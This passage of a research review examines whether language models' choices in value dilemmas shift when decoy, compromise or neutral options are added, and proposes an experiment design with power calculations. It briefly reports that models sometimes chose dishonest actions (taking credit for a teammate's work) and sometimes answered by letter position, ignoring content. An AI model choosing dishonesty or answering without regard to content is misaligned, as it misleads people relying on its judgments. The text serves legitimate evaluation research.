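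Jev falls between the two, which suggests that its score for an option also depends partly on the other options. The comparison is imperfect because the systems are different models with different training. The Qwen model was also right only 55% of the time when it chose between the correct label and the rival, compared with 73% for Jev and 75% for Kev, so some of its instability may come from being bad at the task.

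Satisfying IIA didn't make Kev better on long lists. Every wrong label, including a paraphrase of the rival, lowered the correct label's probability. With 255 options, most of them unrelated, accuracy on these difficult texts fell to 58% for Kev and 63% for Jev.

The researchers also had Jev score each label separately by asking a yes-or-no question about it. With this method, adding labels changed the log ratio of the original labels' "yes" probabilities by less than 0.02. But choosing the label with the highest "yes" probability was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than choosing from the list, and the gap widened to almost 16 points with 128 options. Seeing the alternatives evidently helps Jev tell similar labels apart, but it also makes the odds between two labels depend on which others are listed.

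A two-step method called Runoff recovers most of that accuracy in other models. In *Consider, Then Choose* (Huang, Teng and colleagues, 2026), a model first scored each option separately and kept the best few. It then compared only those, with each option appearing once in every position. With 20 options, two open models averaged 73.8% accuracy this way and 73.0% when they chose from the full list. Reordering the options never changed their answers.

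Huang and colleagues designed Runoff to remove the effect of order, but it can also limit the effect of added options, because an option that doesn't make the shortlist can't influence the final comparison. In their tests, however, the shortlist had at least three places. With the group message added to Dana's dilemma, all three actions would make the shortlist, so the message could still affect the choice between the other two.

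### Choosing between investments

Choosing an investment is more like a value dilemma than text classification is, because there may be no correct answer. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between portfolios with different average returns and levels of risk. One portfolio might return 5% a year with a standard deviation of 10%, and another 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning. Seven of the models were open and five were commercial, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

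Buchanan and Foster tested six conditions that a consistent chooser should meet:

- **Completeness:** the model picks one of the listed options.
- **Reflexivity:** it gives two identical portfolios equal probability.
- **Monotonicity:** it prefers a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk.
- **Transitivity:** if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Continuity:** as one portfolio gradually improves from worse than another to better, the model passes through a point of indifference.
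- **IIA:** adding a portfolio that is worse than both others leaves the odds between them unchanged.

All the models met monotonicity perfectly, and transitivity scores ranged from 0.86 to 1. The models did much worse on IIA, which Buchanan and Foster scored for each menu as

$$I = \frac{2}{1 + e^{|D|}},$$

where D is the log-odds shift after adding the third portfolio. A score of 1 means no change. If the odds double or halve, the score is about 0.67, and if they triple or fall to a third, it is 0.5. The last column of the table converts each model's average score back into a change in odds, as if every menu had changed equally.

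| Model | Reflexivity | IIA | Equivalent change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.920 | 1.2 times |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.088 | 0.824 | 1.4 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.802 | 1.5 times |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.269 | 0.763 | 1.6 times |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.014 | 0.644 | 2.1 times |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 0.586 | 2.4 times |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 0.503 | 3.0 times |
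| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.498 | 3.0 times |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.797 | 0.327 | 5.1 times |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.001 | 0.322 | 5.2 times |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 0.301 | 5.6 times |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 0.122 | 15.4 times |

Eleven of the 12 models scored lower on reflexivity than on IIA, although Buchanan and Foster call IIA the weakest of the six conditions. Most models strongly favored one position when the two portfolios were identical. This preference does no harm when the options are the same, and Buchanan and Foster corrected for position when they measured IIA. They suggest that sensitivity to position and sensitivity to added options are related, but the link is loose. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had one of the worst reflexivity scores and one of the better IIA scores, and Gemma 2 had the reverse.

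Strong preferences may also lower a model's IIA score. If a model's log-odds are all twice as large, the same proportional change produces twice the shift. Among the open models, Gemma 4 responded most strongly to differences between portfolios and had the lowest IIA score, while Llama 3.1 (8B) responded least and had the highest. Buchanan and Foster also trained three versions of Llama that differed only in the strength of their preferences. The IIA score fell from 0.95 for the version with the weakest preferences to 0.50 for the one with the strongest. A model that almost never changes its choice may therefore still have a low score.

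Random sampling also lowers some of the scores. For the OpenAI and Anthropic models, Buchanan and Foster estimated the odds from 50 answers per menu and didn't subtract the sampling noise. A model with no preference could easily pick one portfolio 22 times out of 50 before an option is added and 28 times after, which would score 0.76 even though the model's preferences hadn't changed. Sampling noise can't explain the results for Gemma 4 or the other open models, because the researchers read those models' probabilities directly.

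Training can make the odds of choosing one portfolio over another more stable. When Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) only to have a particular attitude to risk, its IIA score fell from 0.92 to 0.36 for one target attitude and 0.59 for another. The scores rose to 0.95 and 0.80 when they added several consistency goals, including a penalty for changing the odds when a third portfolio appeared. They tested only the same kind of portfolio choice, so it is unclear whether the stability would carry over to other decisions.

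### From labels and portfolios to values

Neither study tested a choice between values. A text usually has a correct label, so if an added label moves Jev toward the correct one, it may have improved Jev's reading of the text without changing any preference. The portfolio choices do involve preferences, but a model's attitude to financial risk is weak evidence of how it weighs Dana's privacy against her safety.

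The studies can't show a decoy effect in these simpler choices either. The added portfolio was worse than both of the others, like the control candidate in the hiring experiments, and the IIA score ignores the direction of the shift. Making the third portfolio worse than only one of the others would turn the experiment into a decoy test. The study of Jev lists decoy and compromise designs as future work.

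Even if shifts in a value dilemma were as large as Jev's, they would matter mainly when the choice was already close. A log-odds shift of 0.3 would raise a model's probability of disclosing Dana's seizure from 50% to 57%, but only from 95% to 96%.

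## Adding compromise options to value dilemmas given to language models

Language models often choose a compromise when a value dilemma offers one, but how often seems to depend on who wrote the compromise. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave people and 15 models two versions of 307 dilemmas, one with two actions and one with four. Other tests rule compromises out. For example, the prompt in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) forbids models from "offering compromise solutions".

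About half of the dilemmas (156) ask what a person should do. To write them, GPT-5 turned film plots into short stories that end in a choice between two defensible actions. In the other 151, an AI makes the decision. These come from AIRiskDilemmas, the dataset used in LitmusValues. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates that dataset with a choice between "report a lie" and "allowing the lie to continue to save a life".

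Choi and colleagues added a compromise and a reframed action to each dilemma. The compromise keeps a central aim of each original action and includes a concrete rule for trading those aims off. The reframed action changes the problem by bringing in a new principle, a person nobody had considered, or a different time scale or institution. In Dana's dilemma, the restriction without a reason is a compromise. A reframed action might be to require a medical check for every roofer before any high work, so that the question is no longer about Dana alone.

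After training, current or former graduate students wrote the added actions for 164 dilemmas without help from AI. GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143, and the researchers removed the ones they found unsuitable. Each model answered five differently worded prompts per dilemma, with the actions shuffled, and its most frequent answer counted as its choice. Five people from a small pool of mostly young adults judged each dilemma. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which their developers have since replaced.

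### The authorship gap

The table shows how often each group chose the compromise, and how often it chose either of the added actions.

| Who chose | Compromise (human-written) | Either added action (human-written) | Compromise (by GPT-5) | Either added action (by GPT-5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34.8% | 60.4% | 37.8% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5 | 32.3% | 45.1% | 69.9% | 90.2% |
| Other closed models | 29.3% | 45.4% | 55.0% | 86.1% |
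| Open models | 20.4% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 75.1% |
| All 15 models | 25.9% | 41.0% | 52.1% | 82.0% |

People chose the added actions about equally often whoever had written them, but the average model chose them twice as often when GPT-5 was the author. Combining the two sets of dilemmas hides this difference, because over all 307, people chose an added action 61% of the time and the average model 60%.

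The gap also qualifies one of the study's main findings, that people and models often prefer a compromise to either original action. The average model chose human-written compromises 25.9% of the time, close to the 25% expected from picking at random among four actions, while the original actions in those dilemmas averaged 29.5% each. Closed models still slightly preferred the compromise, but open models chose it much less often than the average original action (20% against 33%). Only the compromises written by GPT-5 were clearly popular with models in general.

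Even so, the comparison can't show that GPT-5's authorship caused the difference, because GPT-5 and the human writers worked on different dilemmas. AI-facing dilemmas made up 54% of the set with human-written actions and 43% of the set with GPT-5's. Human writers could also skip dilemmas they found intractable. Models may have found the original actions less appealing in the dilemmas GPT-5 worked on. Choi and colleagues therefore call the gap descriptive.

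Differences between the dilemmas probably don't explain all of it. If GPT-5's dilemmas had been easier to resolve, people should also have chosen the added actions more often in those dilemmas, but their rate rose by only two points. Samples of this size could miss a true difference of about ten points in people's choices by chance, but not a difference of 41 points.

Any preference GPT-5 has for its own writing can explain only a small part of the gap, because its rate rose by 45 points when it was choosing among its own suggestions and the other models' rates rose by about 41. A general preference for machine-written text is harder to rule out. GPT-5 also wrote or reworded the original actions in all 307 dilemmas, so a list with human-written additions mixed two styles, and the models may have avoided the two entries that read differently.

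GPT-5 may also have written better compromises. Choi and colleagues had 13 models write added actions for the 164 dilemmas that people had worked on, and online evaluators compared the results from three of the models and the human writers in pairs. GPT-5's compromises won 58% of their comparisons and human-written ones won 29%. Trained raters saw the largest difference in whether a compromise had a sound way of resolving conflicts between the two aims, where GPT-5 scored 88.5 out of 100 and people scored 57.8. Feasibility scores were closer, at 85.3 and 80.0. Models may give more weight to an explicit rule than people do when choosing an action. But if GPT-5's compromises were simply better, it is odd that the people judging the dilemmas didn't choose them more often.

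Most of the material for a causal test already exists. GPT-5 also wrote actions for the 164 dilemmas that people had worked on, so researchers could present each dilemma twice, once with the human-written additions and once with GPT-5's. Any difference in the models' choices would then come from the added actions. To separate the effects of style and content, researchers would also have to reword the human-written actions without changing what they propose.

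### Values that gained and lost

Choi and colleagues also measured which values the choices served. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled every action with one to three of the 16 values from LitmusValues, and the researchers calculated each value's share of the labels on the chosen actions. The table shows how some of these shares changed, in percentage points, when the list grew from two actions to four.

| Value | Advice: people | Advice: GPT-5 | Advice: Claude Opus 4.5 | AI-facing: people | AI-facing: GPT-5 | AI-facing: Claude Opus 4.5 |
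|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.8 | −7.1 | −7.5 | +4.5 | +0.8 | +1.6 |
| Wisdom | +5.8 | +8.4 | +8.4 | +1.2 | +5.4 | +4.2 |
| Truthfulness | −3.5 | −3.6 | −0.9 | −2.1 | −3.7 | −2.1 |
| Justice | −3.7 | −2.6 | −1.7 | −3.9 | −3.0 | −4.3 |
| Cooperation | −0.3 | +0.9 | 0.0 | +4.1 | +3.4 | +3.9 |
| Adaptability | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +6.2 | +3.4 |
| Privacy | +2.0 | +1.8 | +0.9 | +1.0 | 0.0 | +0.2 |

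People and models differ most on Freedom. In the advice dilemmas, Freedom's share fell by more than seven points for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 and by 4.4 to 6.1 points for five other models, but it hardly changed for people. In the AI-facing dilemmas, its share rose, and the rise was largest among people.

A value's share of the labels can fall just because the added options carry other labels, as with the invented figures for truthfulness and privacy in Dana's dilemma. GPT-5's results look much like this. Freedom fell from 11.7% of its labels to 4.6%, but over all 307 dilemmas, GPT-5 chose an original action only about 34% of the time. If that rate also held in the advice dilemmas, and Freedom kept its 11.7% share among the remaining original choices, those choices alone would have given it a share of about 4.0%. The added actions that GPT-5 chose would have needed to carry the label only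 very rarely to make up the rest. The estimate is rough, because actions can have different numbers of labels, but it shows that Freedom's share could fall this far without any change in how GPT-5 weighs freedom against other values.

People also chose the added actions about 61% of the time, but their Freedom share barely changed, so the added actions they chose must have been labeled Freedom about as often as the original actions they would otherwise have chosen. One reason their share held steady may be that people and models chose different additions. People chose human-written actions more often than GPT-5 did, and chose GPT-5's actions less often. Freedom made up 6.0% of the labels on reframed actions written by people and 2.7% on those written by GPT-5 for the same 75 advice dilemmas. This difference is consistent with that explanation, but it amounts to only about five labels.

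The rise in Wisdom may be even weaker evidence of preferences. The study defines Wisdom as applying sound judgment and carefully considering consequences, which describes almost any decent compromise. A model's Wisdom share would therefore rise even if it chose compromises only because they protect both sides and gave no weight to wisdom itself.

Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance. With 156 advice dilemmas and at most three labels per action, each chooser's results contain at most 468 labels, so a change of one point amounts to fewer than five labels.

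Pooling labels over many dilemmas can also create a pattern that doesn't exist within them. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. Each model answered 12 sets of questions, one for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders. In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's choices loosely fitted a single ranking of moral principles, meaning it favored the higher-ranked principle at least half the time. Reversing the order of the two violations changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to fit one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

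Averaging each model's answers gave four of the five models a consistent ranking. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the model's 12 sets. Wasson and colleagues tested only pairs, so their study can't show what an added option does, but it suggests that the average changes in Choi's study may not describe what happened in any particular dilemma.

### Safety dilemmas and the wording of the prompt

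One exception was advice dilemmas about safety and security, where the models rarely preferred either kind of added action. Choi and colleagues suggest that decisive action seems better when someone could get hurt. The advice dilemmas fall into eight categories of about 20 each, so this result rests on a small number of stories. The researchers report no such exception for the AI-facing dilemmas, where compromises did especially well on environmental questions.

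A compromise that leaves someone half protected may be worse than either a full rescue or none, so it makes sense to avoid such compromises. But in Dana's case, the restriction protects her fully if the supervisor complies. A model could therefore avoid compromises in most safety dilemmas and still choose the restriction in hers.

The prompt also encouraged models to choose the added actions by instructing them to consider whether each action was ethical, feasible and helpful in resolving the conflict. Writers had followed almost the same criteria for the added actions, making them ethically defensible, realistic and able to reduce the conflict. The original actions did not have to reduce the conflict.

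Choi and colleagues tested how much the prompt's wording mattered by giving 12 of the models other versions of it. All 12 chose the added actions less often with a neutral version than with the original. With a version about resolving conflict, every model chose them more often than with the neutral version, and 11 chose them more often than with the original. When asked only what was ethical, several models chose fewer compromises and more reframed actions. So how often a model chooses compromises depends partly on what it is asked to look for. People's choices might change with the wording too, but this comparison covered only models.

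### Whether the original choice changed

These results don't show whether the added actions changed the relative odds of models choosing each of the two original ones, because the published tables give rates for the added actions but no separate shares for the originals. Even those shares would be hard to interpret if pooled across dilemmas, because "Option A" means something different in each one.

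A more useful measure would be how often a model picked one of the original actions when given the pair and the other when given all four options. In Dana's dilemma, that would mean switching from disclosing to withholding, not from disclosing to the restriction. Changes in wording or order would cause some of these switches anyway, so their rate would need to be compared with the rate of switching between two runs of the two-action version.

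There may be few such switches to find. When GPT-5 wrote the additions, the average model chose an original action in only 18% of dilemmas, or about 26 of the 143. Those 26 are also unlikely to be typical, since they are the cases where the model preferred an original action to two alternatives. The study also reduces five answers to one, so it would miss a change that fell short of a majority.

Even if the odds did change, the study couldn't separate the effects of the compromise and the reframed action, because the two always appeared together. One possible reason for a change is a similarity effect, in which a lopsided compromise should take choices mainly from the action it resembles. Trained raters scored how evenly each compromise served the two original aims, and gave human-written ones 57 out of 100 and GPT-5's 80.

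The study also can't show a decoy effect, because the added actions had to be good enough for a sensible person to choose. It can't show a compromise effect either, because the compromise is itself the middle option.

### Answers of "equal" and "depends"

Mahajan and colleagues tested a different kind of option, which let models answer that the two sides were equal or that it depends. They studied the gap between 24 models' stated priorities and the values that the models' choices serve. They measured stated priorities with general questions, such as whether privacy should take priority over truthfulness, and choices with 3,000 dilemmas from AIRiskDilemmas. They ran both parts with the added options and also without them, so that the model had to pick a side.

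They left out the neutral answers when ranking the 16 values, then compared a model's two rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

| Neutral answers allowed in | Match between stated and chosen values |
|---|---|
| Neither part | Varies widely between models |
| The general questions only | Higher for most models |
| Both parts | Near zero or negative for many models |

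For the largest Llama 3.1 model, allowing neutral answers to the general questions raised the match from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that this removed comparisons on which the model had no firm view. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, more capable models had better matches when only the general questions allowed neutral answers (a correlation of 0.58), but there was no significant link when models always had to pick a side.

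The drop in the third row may have occurred because too few choices remained to rank the values reliably. Two versions of Mistral's 8B model gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas, and the researchers excluded models only when more than 99% of their answers were neutral. A model just under that limit would have about 30 decisive choices left from 3,000 dilemmas, which is hardly enough to rank 16 values. Its two rankings would match poorly even if its preferences hadn't changed.

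The order of the answers may also have mattered. In the dilemmas, the two actions were always A and B, "equal" was always C and "depends" was always D, so a model that favors later letters would look undecided. The study doesn't directly compare the rankings from forced and unforced choices in the dilemmas, so it can't show whether the neutral answers changed how often models chose one action relative to the other or just replaced many of those choices.

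How often a model is neutral seems to depend on which values conflict. In *Are We Aligned?* (2025), models consistently put safety ahead of autonomy and transparency. But when fairness conflicted with privacy, more than half of the answers from Google's Gemini Flash models and Microsoft's phi-4 showed no clear preference, though a test that forces a choice would still produce a winner.

However, a neutral answer differs from a compromise because it doesn't settle what to do. If Dana's supervisor asks about the high roof and the model replies that it depends, the supervisor learns no more than if the model had declined to discuss Dana's health. This effectively withholds the information, but the test would leave the answer out of the ranking. Removing neutral answers may make the ranking a better measure of a model's firm preferences but less useful for predicting what the model would do.

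Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions and told it to always favor the higher-ranked value. This didn't reliably make the models' choices match their rankings, and the Claude models' choices consistently matched less well than before. A ranking therefore seems to be a poor guide to how a model will decide, even when the model is given that ranking, at least when it covers 16 values.

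### The missing test with a dominated action

No preprint available by early December 2026 appears to report adding a strictly dominated action to a language model's value dilemma, though a journal article or an unpublished test could exist. The closest experiments each lack one part of this design. Hao and Lewis gave people ethical choices with dominated options, Valkanova and Yordanov gave models dominated job candidates, and *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* added labels to text classification. Choi and colleagues gave models value dilemmas, but the actions they added were attractive.

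*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) also comes close to a direct test, but it added irrelevant text instead of an extra action. In one set of tests, where models judged other people's behavior, the added text changed the probabilities of their verdicts by averages of about 6% to 48%. Adding an action also adds text, so a decoy test has to rule out that any extra words would have had the same effect.

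Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) list the effect of a third alternative among the questions that their experiments in *Think Before You Lie* didn't address. Their dilemmas offer an honest and a dishonest action, and the researchers can vary how much a person loses by being honest. In one, a manager praises someone for a teammate's analysis. The person can correct the manager and lose a raise of $1,000 to $100,000, or accept the praise and say nothing.

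The models favored honesty in about 80% of cases when they answered immediately, and more often when they reasoned first. Their dishonest answers were also less stable. Rewording the dilemma or sampling a new answer changed many dishonest choices to honest ones but rarely did the reverse. A decoy that favors honesty might therefore change more answers than one that favors dishonesty. But since rewording alone has this effect, some of those changes would have happened without the decoy.

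Either kind of decoy would be easy to write for this dilemma. A decoy for silently accepting the praise could be to accept it and add that the teammate contributed nothing, which is less honest and brings no larger raise. A decoy for giving proper credit could be to correct the manager without naming the teammate, which gives up the same raise and does less for the teammate. Yuan and colleagues read the probability of each answer directly from the open models, and a decoy test could do the same.

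## How to test for decoy and compromise effects in value dilemmas

Adding a dominated action to a model's value dilemma is easy, but a careless test can show a false effect or miss a real one. Dana's dilemma can serve as a worked example, with disclosing and withholding as the two original actions.

### Finding a close choice

The researcher first needs a version of the dilemma in which the model discloses about half the time. The log-odds shift that raises disclosing from 50% to 60% would raise it from 90% to only 93%, and detecting that smaller rise takes more than three times as many answers. The researcher can get close to 50% by changing a background fact without rewording the two actions. If the model withholds when Dana's seizure was five years ago and discloses when it was last week, it should disclose about half the time for some date in between.

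An even split can be misleading, however, because a model may give the same answer letter whatever the letter stands for. Won, Jang and Kim (2026) call this position lock in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas, asking each model each dilemma 20 times with the options in one order and 20 times with the labels swapped. In one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times, so it chose each action half the time, as an undecided model would.

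Won and colleagues counted a dilemma as locked if the model's most common letter was the same in both orders. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on all 18 dilemmas, Opus 4.8 on 11, Claude Sonnet 5 on nine and GPT-5.5 on none. An undecided model would look locked on about six of the 18 by chance. With 20 answers per order, it has a 41% chance of a majority for A and the same chance of a majority for B, so the majorities match with probability 2 × 0.41², or about 0.34. The counts for DeepSeek and Opus are clearly higher than six, but Sonnet's could be chance.

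A researcher who keeps only the dilemmas with an even split will therefore collect many in which a locked model ignored the content. A decoy can't change those answers, so the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model resists decoys. To avoid this, the researcher can check the two orders separately and keep a dilemma only if the model discloses in, say, 30% to 70% of answers in each. A fully locked model would disclose in 0% of answers in one order and 100% in the other.

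Locking also depends on how the researcher accesses the model and whether reasoning is turned on. Opus 4.8 was locked on 61% of dilemmas through Anthropic's subscription command-line tool, 39% through the API, and 22% through the API with reasoning turned on. Researchers should therefore keep the same setup throughout the experiment.

Refusals should be counted separately from choices. Opus declined to choose in 10% of its answers through the API. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused or hedged in 26 of its 40 answers to one dilemma, but the software that Won and colleagues first used counted a stray A or B in those replies as a choice. This made the model seem locked into one option when it had mostly declined to choose.

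The researcher should also rerun the two-action version in the main experiment. Suppose the model truly discloses 60% of the time but, by chance, disclosed in only half of its answers during the search. If those answers served as the baseline, a return to 60% on the longer list would look like a decoy effect.

### Checking the decoy

The next step is to confirm that the model sees the group message as worse than disclosing, but at least as good as withholding in some respect. Asking which action it prefers overall can't establish this, because a consistent model that is indifferent between disclosing and withholding, and prefers disclosing to the group message, will also prefer withholding to the group message.

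The researcher should instead ask about one attribute at a time, with each question in a new conversation. The first question is which of two actions tells the supervisor more, and the second is which leaves Dana more privacy. The group message qualifies as a decoy if it does worse than disclosing on both questions but better than withholding on the first. The researcher can then ask the model for an overall choice between disclosing and the group message, and it should choose disclosing almost every time. *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour* reports a human experiment with gambles in which participants chose the dominated decoys in only 2% of trials.

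An overall choice between withholding and the group message is still informative. Rath and Marupudi's account predicts a stronger effect when the decoy is easy to compare with the target and hard to compare with the competitor. A model that chooses disclosing over the group message 99% of the time, but withholding over it only 75% of the time, should therefore be more affected by this decoy than a model that rejects the group message 99% of the time in both comparisons.

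Answers to separate questions may be inconsistent, though. In August 2026, Ford, Bahk and colleagues tested this with six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 (*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*). The models read a description of a person's preferences and estimated what that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Some questions asked for the most the person would pay for one item. Others asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another.

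The two kinds of answer should match. If someone would pay $400 for one flight and $300 for another, and both cost $250, the first flight's price would have to rise by $100 to make them equally attractive. Depending on the model, the two answers disagreed by more than chance would explain in 42% to 88% of comparisons, and they clearly favored opposite offers in 2% to 13%.

These were judgments about money on another person's behalf, so the rates may differ for ethical questions. But the models disagreed about amounts much more often than about which offer was better, which is a reason to check a decoy with direct comparisons instead of separate scores for privacy and information. The researcher can also reverse each question, asking which action leaves Dana less privacy, and drop any decoy whose answers conflict.

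### Six lists of actions

The main experiment uses six lists of actions. All six include disclosing and withholding, and five add a third action. The scores below are invented and use the same scale as before, where disclosing scores 8 for information and 3 for privacy, and withholding scores 2 for information and 9 for privacy.

| Added action | Supervisor learns | Privacy kept | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
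| None | | | Baseline |
| Group message | 6 | 1 | Decoy for disclosing |
| False assurance | 0 | 9 | Decoy for withholding |
| Full file | 10 | 0 | Makes disclosing the middle action |
| Deletion: decline to answer and delete what Dana said | 1 | 10 | Makes withholding the middle action |
| Gossip: tell the crew but not the supervisor | 1 | 2 | Control, worse than both |

The main test for a decoy effect compares the list containing the group message with the one containing the false assurance. Both lists have three actions, as in Wedell's gambles, so length can't explain a difference between them. The control shows whether any bad third action changes the odds, and the two-action list allows a test of regularity.

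An extreme action has to be one the model might plausibly choose. In the experiment with gambles, the researchers adjusted the extreme options until participants liked them about as much as the original ones, and participants chose them in 27% of trials. A model might never forward Dana's full file, in which case the test would need a milder extreme, such as telling the supervisor about Dana's seizure and the medicine she takes for it. The instructions should also state the firm's privacy rules in the same words for every list of actions, because an added action might otherwise hint at what the firm allows.

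### Orders, labels and repeated runs

The experiment should use every possible order of the actions equally often, which means two orders for two actions and six for three. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, being first in a list of three products lowered a product's chance of being chosen by 16 to 37 percentage points across six models. Most decoy effects are smaller. If the group message always came last, adding it would also move one of the original actions from the end of the list to the middle.

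Labels can matter separately from order. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites evidence that models' preference for particular letters affects their choices more than their preference for particular positions in the list. Drawing new random codes for each prompt, such as K7 and R2, would prevent labels from favoring any one action. Neutral labels probably wouldn't hide a real effect, because when *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* renamed its options in the style of "Option 37" and moved their meanings into descriptions, the shifts were as large as before or larger.

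Each answer should come from a new conversation at the model's normal sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. Lowering the temperature to zero makes answers more repeatable but can make the experiment less precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example that fits dilemmas well, in which the probability of one answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At zero temperature, each probability becomes 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4.

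Token probabilities avoid sampling noise, but they work only when the model answers without reasoning first, and Won and colleagues found more locking in that condition. It therefore makes sense to run the experiment once with token probabilities and once with sampled answers after reasoning. The researcher can also repeat the two-action list to measure how much the results vary when nothing has changed, and then subtract that noise, as the study of Jev did.

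### How many dilemmas and answers

Suppose the goal is to detect a rise in disclosing from 50% to 60%, with an 80% chance of success and a 5% risk of a false alarm. For two separate groups of independent choices, the number needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.6, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385. MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test* uses a slightly different approximation and gets 389.

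Comparing the two decoys with each other takes fewer choices. If the group message raises disclosing to 60% and the false assurance lowers it to 40%, the gap is twice as large, and the same table gives 99 choices per list.

Collecting 389 answers to Dana's dilemma on each list would be enough to test whether the group message affects this model's response to this prompt. It would reveal little about value dilemmas in general, because answers to one dilemma tend to be alike. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard adjustment for grouped data, which multiplies the required sample by

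$$1 + \rho(m - 1),$$

where m is the number of answers per dilemma and ρ measures how alike they are. With 24 answers per dilemma and ρ = 0.2, the multiplier is 5.6, so each list needs about 2,180 answers spread over 91 dilemmas. If a model always gives the same answer to the same dilemma, ρ is 1 and each list needs 389 dilemmas, no matter how often the researcher repeats them.

That calculation assumes different dilemmas for each list. Using the same dilemmas for both is more efficient, because the researcher can compare each dilemma with itself. Miller gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for comparing two lists:

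$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(\omega^2 + \sigma_1^2/K + \sigma_2^2/K)}{\delta^2}.$$

Here n is the number of dilemmas, K is the number of answers to each dilemma on each list, and δ is the average change to detect, set at 0.10. The variance of a single answer, σ², is 0.25 when the model discloses half the time and 0.24 when it discloses 60% of the time. The variance of the decoy's true effect across dilemmas is ω². Nobody has measured ω², so the table uses two guesses.

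| Answers per dilemma on each list | Dilemmas needed if the effect's standard deviation is 15 points | Dilemmas needed if it is 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 403 | 456 |
| 24 | 34 | 87 |
| 96 | 22 | 75 |
| Exact token probabilities | 18 | 71 |

Going from 24 to 96 answers per dilemma quadruples the cost of each dilemma but reduces the number of dilemmas needed by only 12, so after the first couple of dozen answers the money is better spent on new dilemmas. These need to involve different conflicts, because changing Dana's name or moving her from a roof to a crane adds little independent evidence. The smallest numbers in the table are too low, because the usual methods for grouped data become unreliable with few groups. Didenko and colleagues cite a common minimum of about 50 groups.

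A reasonable plan is to use 100 dilemmas and collect 24 answers per list. This gives four answers for each of the six orders of a three-action list, or 12 for each order of the two-action list. The total is 14,400 answers per model.

For each dilemma, the researcher calculates one log-odds shift per added action, then averages the shifts over dilemmas. Adding 0.5 to each answer count keeps the log-odds finite when a count is zero. The researcher can calculate a confidence interval by repeatedly drawing whole dilemmas at random, with all their answers. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes this method. It can also correct for the several comparisons this experiment would run.

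### Predictions to write down in advance

The table shows how each effect should change the odds between disclosing and withholding. Writing the predictions down before collecting data prevents the researcher from choosing an effect to fit the results afterward.

| Added action | Decoy effect | Compromise effect | Similarity effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group message | Toward disclosing | | Toward withholding |
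| False assurance | Toward withholding | | Toward disclosing |
| Full file | | Toward disclosing | Toward withholding |
| Deletion | | Toward withholding | Toward disclosing |
| Gossip (control) | No change | No change | No change |

How often the model chooses the added action helps to tell these effects apart. For a decoy effect, the model should rarely choose the decoy, perhaps less than 5% of the time. If the model chooses the group message 15% of the time, mostly in place of disclosing, that is a similarity effect. If it hardly ever chooses the group message but still chooses disclosing less often than it did without that option, that is a repulsion effect. A model that chooses the group message a third of the time may always be choosing the same position, since each action appears in each position equally often.

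The full file could cause a compromise effect and a similarity effect at once, and the two would partly cancel out. An average shift near zero could therefore hide large opposite shifts in different dilemmas, so the researcher should also check how widely the shifts vary. If every added action, including the control, moves the odds toward disclosing, the likely cause is the longer list or the extra text.

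Before starting, the researcher should choose a range of effects too small to matter, such as −0.2 to 0.2, which corresponds to a share between 45% and 55%. The researcher can claim there is no effect only if the whole interval falls inside that range. Including zero is not enough, because an interval from −0.3 to 0.5 includes zero but also includes 0.41, the shift from 50% to 60% that the experiment was designed to detect.

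### When a model has more than one ranking

A model that discloses half the time may weigh safety and privacy about equally in every run, or it may strongly favor safety in some runs and privacy in others. In the second case, a decoy would probably change few of its choices.

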